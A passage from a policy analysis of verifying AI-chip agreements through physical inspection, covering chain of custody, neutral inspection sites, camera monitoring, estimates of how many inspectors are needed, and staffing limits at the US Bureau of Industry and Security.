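The freeze should cause less disruption. At the replacement rate observed at the supercomputing centre, 10,000 chips would need a new part about once every eight days, so a two-day freeze would delay few replacements. For return requests, Avellar and Grunewald argue that owners already know how to swap chips out, and the BIS loans mentioned earlier would limit downtime.

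Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the servers may contain valuable models and data. Shavit suggests removing storage and other sensitive components before taking a server to a neutral inspection site. The memory that holds a running model loses its contents when the power goes off. But removing a drive requires opening the server, so an inspector has to watch, and the owner must not remove any part that stores the chip's key or logs.

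Shavit expects a neutral site to appeal to owners who would rather not let inspectors into their data centres. But if inspectors first see the chip at the gate, the owner could already have swapped it on the way from the rack. As a compromise, the owner could admit one inspector to follow the chip from the rack while the others wait at the neutral site with the test equipment. The server could travel in the kind of tamper-evident packaging that Aarne and Petrie propose for moving parts between factories.

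Permanent cameras might also reveal secrets. Aarne and Petrie propose that a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras and that the feed reveal nothing about what the chips are computing. Cameras can cover doors, racks and technicians' hands without showing screens.

Some owners will still see inspectors as possible spies or saboteurs. Baker argues that governments have accepted comparable risks before. Nearly all disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the US and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. But he acknowledges that governments have tended to treat AI as a lower security priority, so they may tolerate less intrusion. Shavit says that very strict verification can make states less likely to comply.

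Custody also benefits the owner. If both parties watch the chip throughout, the owner can confirm that inspectors haven't damaged it or attached anything to it. Jointly monitored entrances would also protect against theft.

### How many inspectors would it take?

In 2023, Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year to catch a training run of roughly 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

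The estimate is for a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. It assumes that there are 10 million chips worldwide, more than five times the stock in 2022, and that each is three times as fast as an H100. It also assumes that inspectors always receive the chips they select.

One thousand chips a year is about four per working day. Shavit thinks this is realistic, especially if owners send the chips to a central location. That rate may be optimistic if inspectors must also follow each chip from its rack and identify it in two ways. If those steps halved the rate, the same programme would need 464 inspectors, plus staff to maintain the registry and investigate discrepancies.

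The number of chips has grown fast since 2023, so 10 million may now be too low. The required sample grows in proportion to the world's total computing power, so 50 million chips of the same speed would require about 1.16 million examinations and 1,160 inspectors. But if the agreement covered only runs of 10^26 operations or more, which are easier to find, 50 million chips would require about 116,000 examinations, half of Shavit's original number.

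BIS has far fewer people for this work. According to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), BIS had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30. At Shavit's rate, 12 officers who did nothing else could examine 12,000 chips a year, about 5% of his total, but they have many other goods to check. Kurland testified that BIS carried out a record number of end-use checks in 2023, but that most of them concerned Russian and Iranian evasion or exports that might reach China.

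The head of export enforcement at BIS told Congress in February that resources were "spread thin", and put his unit's funding at $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year (Peters, 2026). Legis1 reports that in July the head of BIS called the unit "overburdened" while defending a request for $450 million for the whole agency. He said the increase would let him hire more than 300 enforcement officers. The request includes another 40 export control officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027*.

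Funding alone may not be enough if staff keep leaving. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20% at BIS. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the Department of Commerce as a whole has lost roughly 20% of its staff. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024 but no long-term workforce plan.

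BIS could enforce export rules by concentrating on high-risk buyers, without searching the whole world for secret training runs. The 12,000 examinations would be enough for 40 visits a year with 300 chips sampled at each, the sample size that gave about a 95% chance of detection in the earlier example. Another 40 officers could add about 130 such visits. Accredited private auditors could add more, but BIS should assign them so that owners and manufacturers can't choose their own inspectors.
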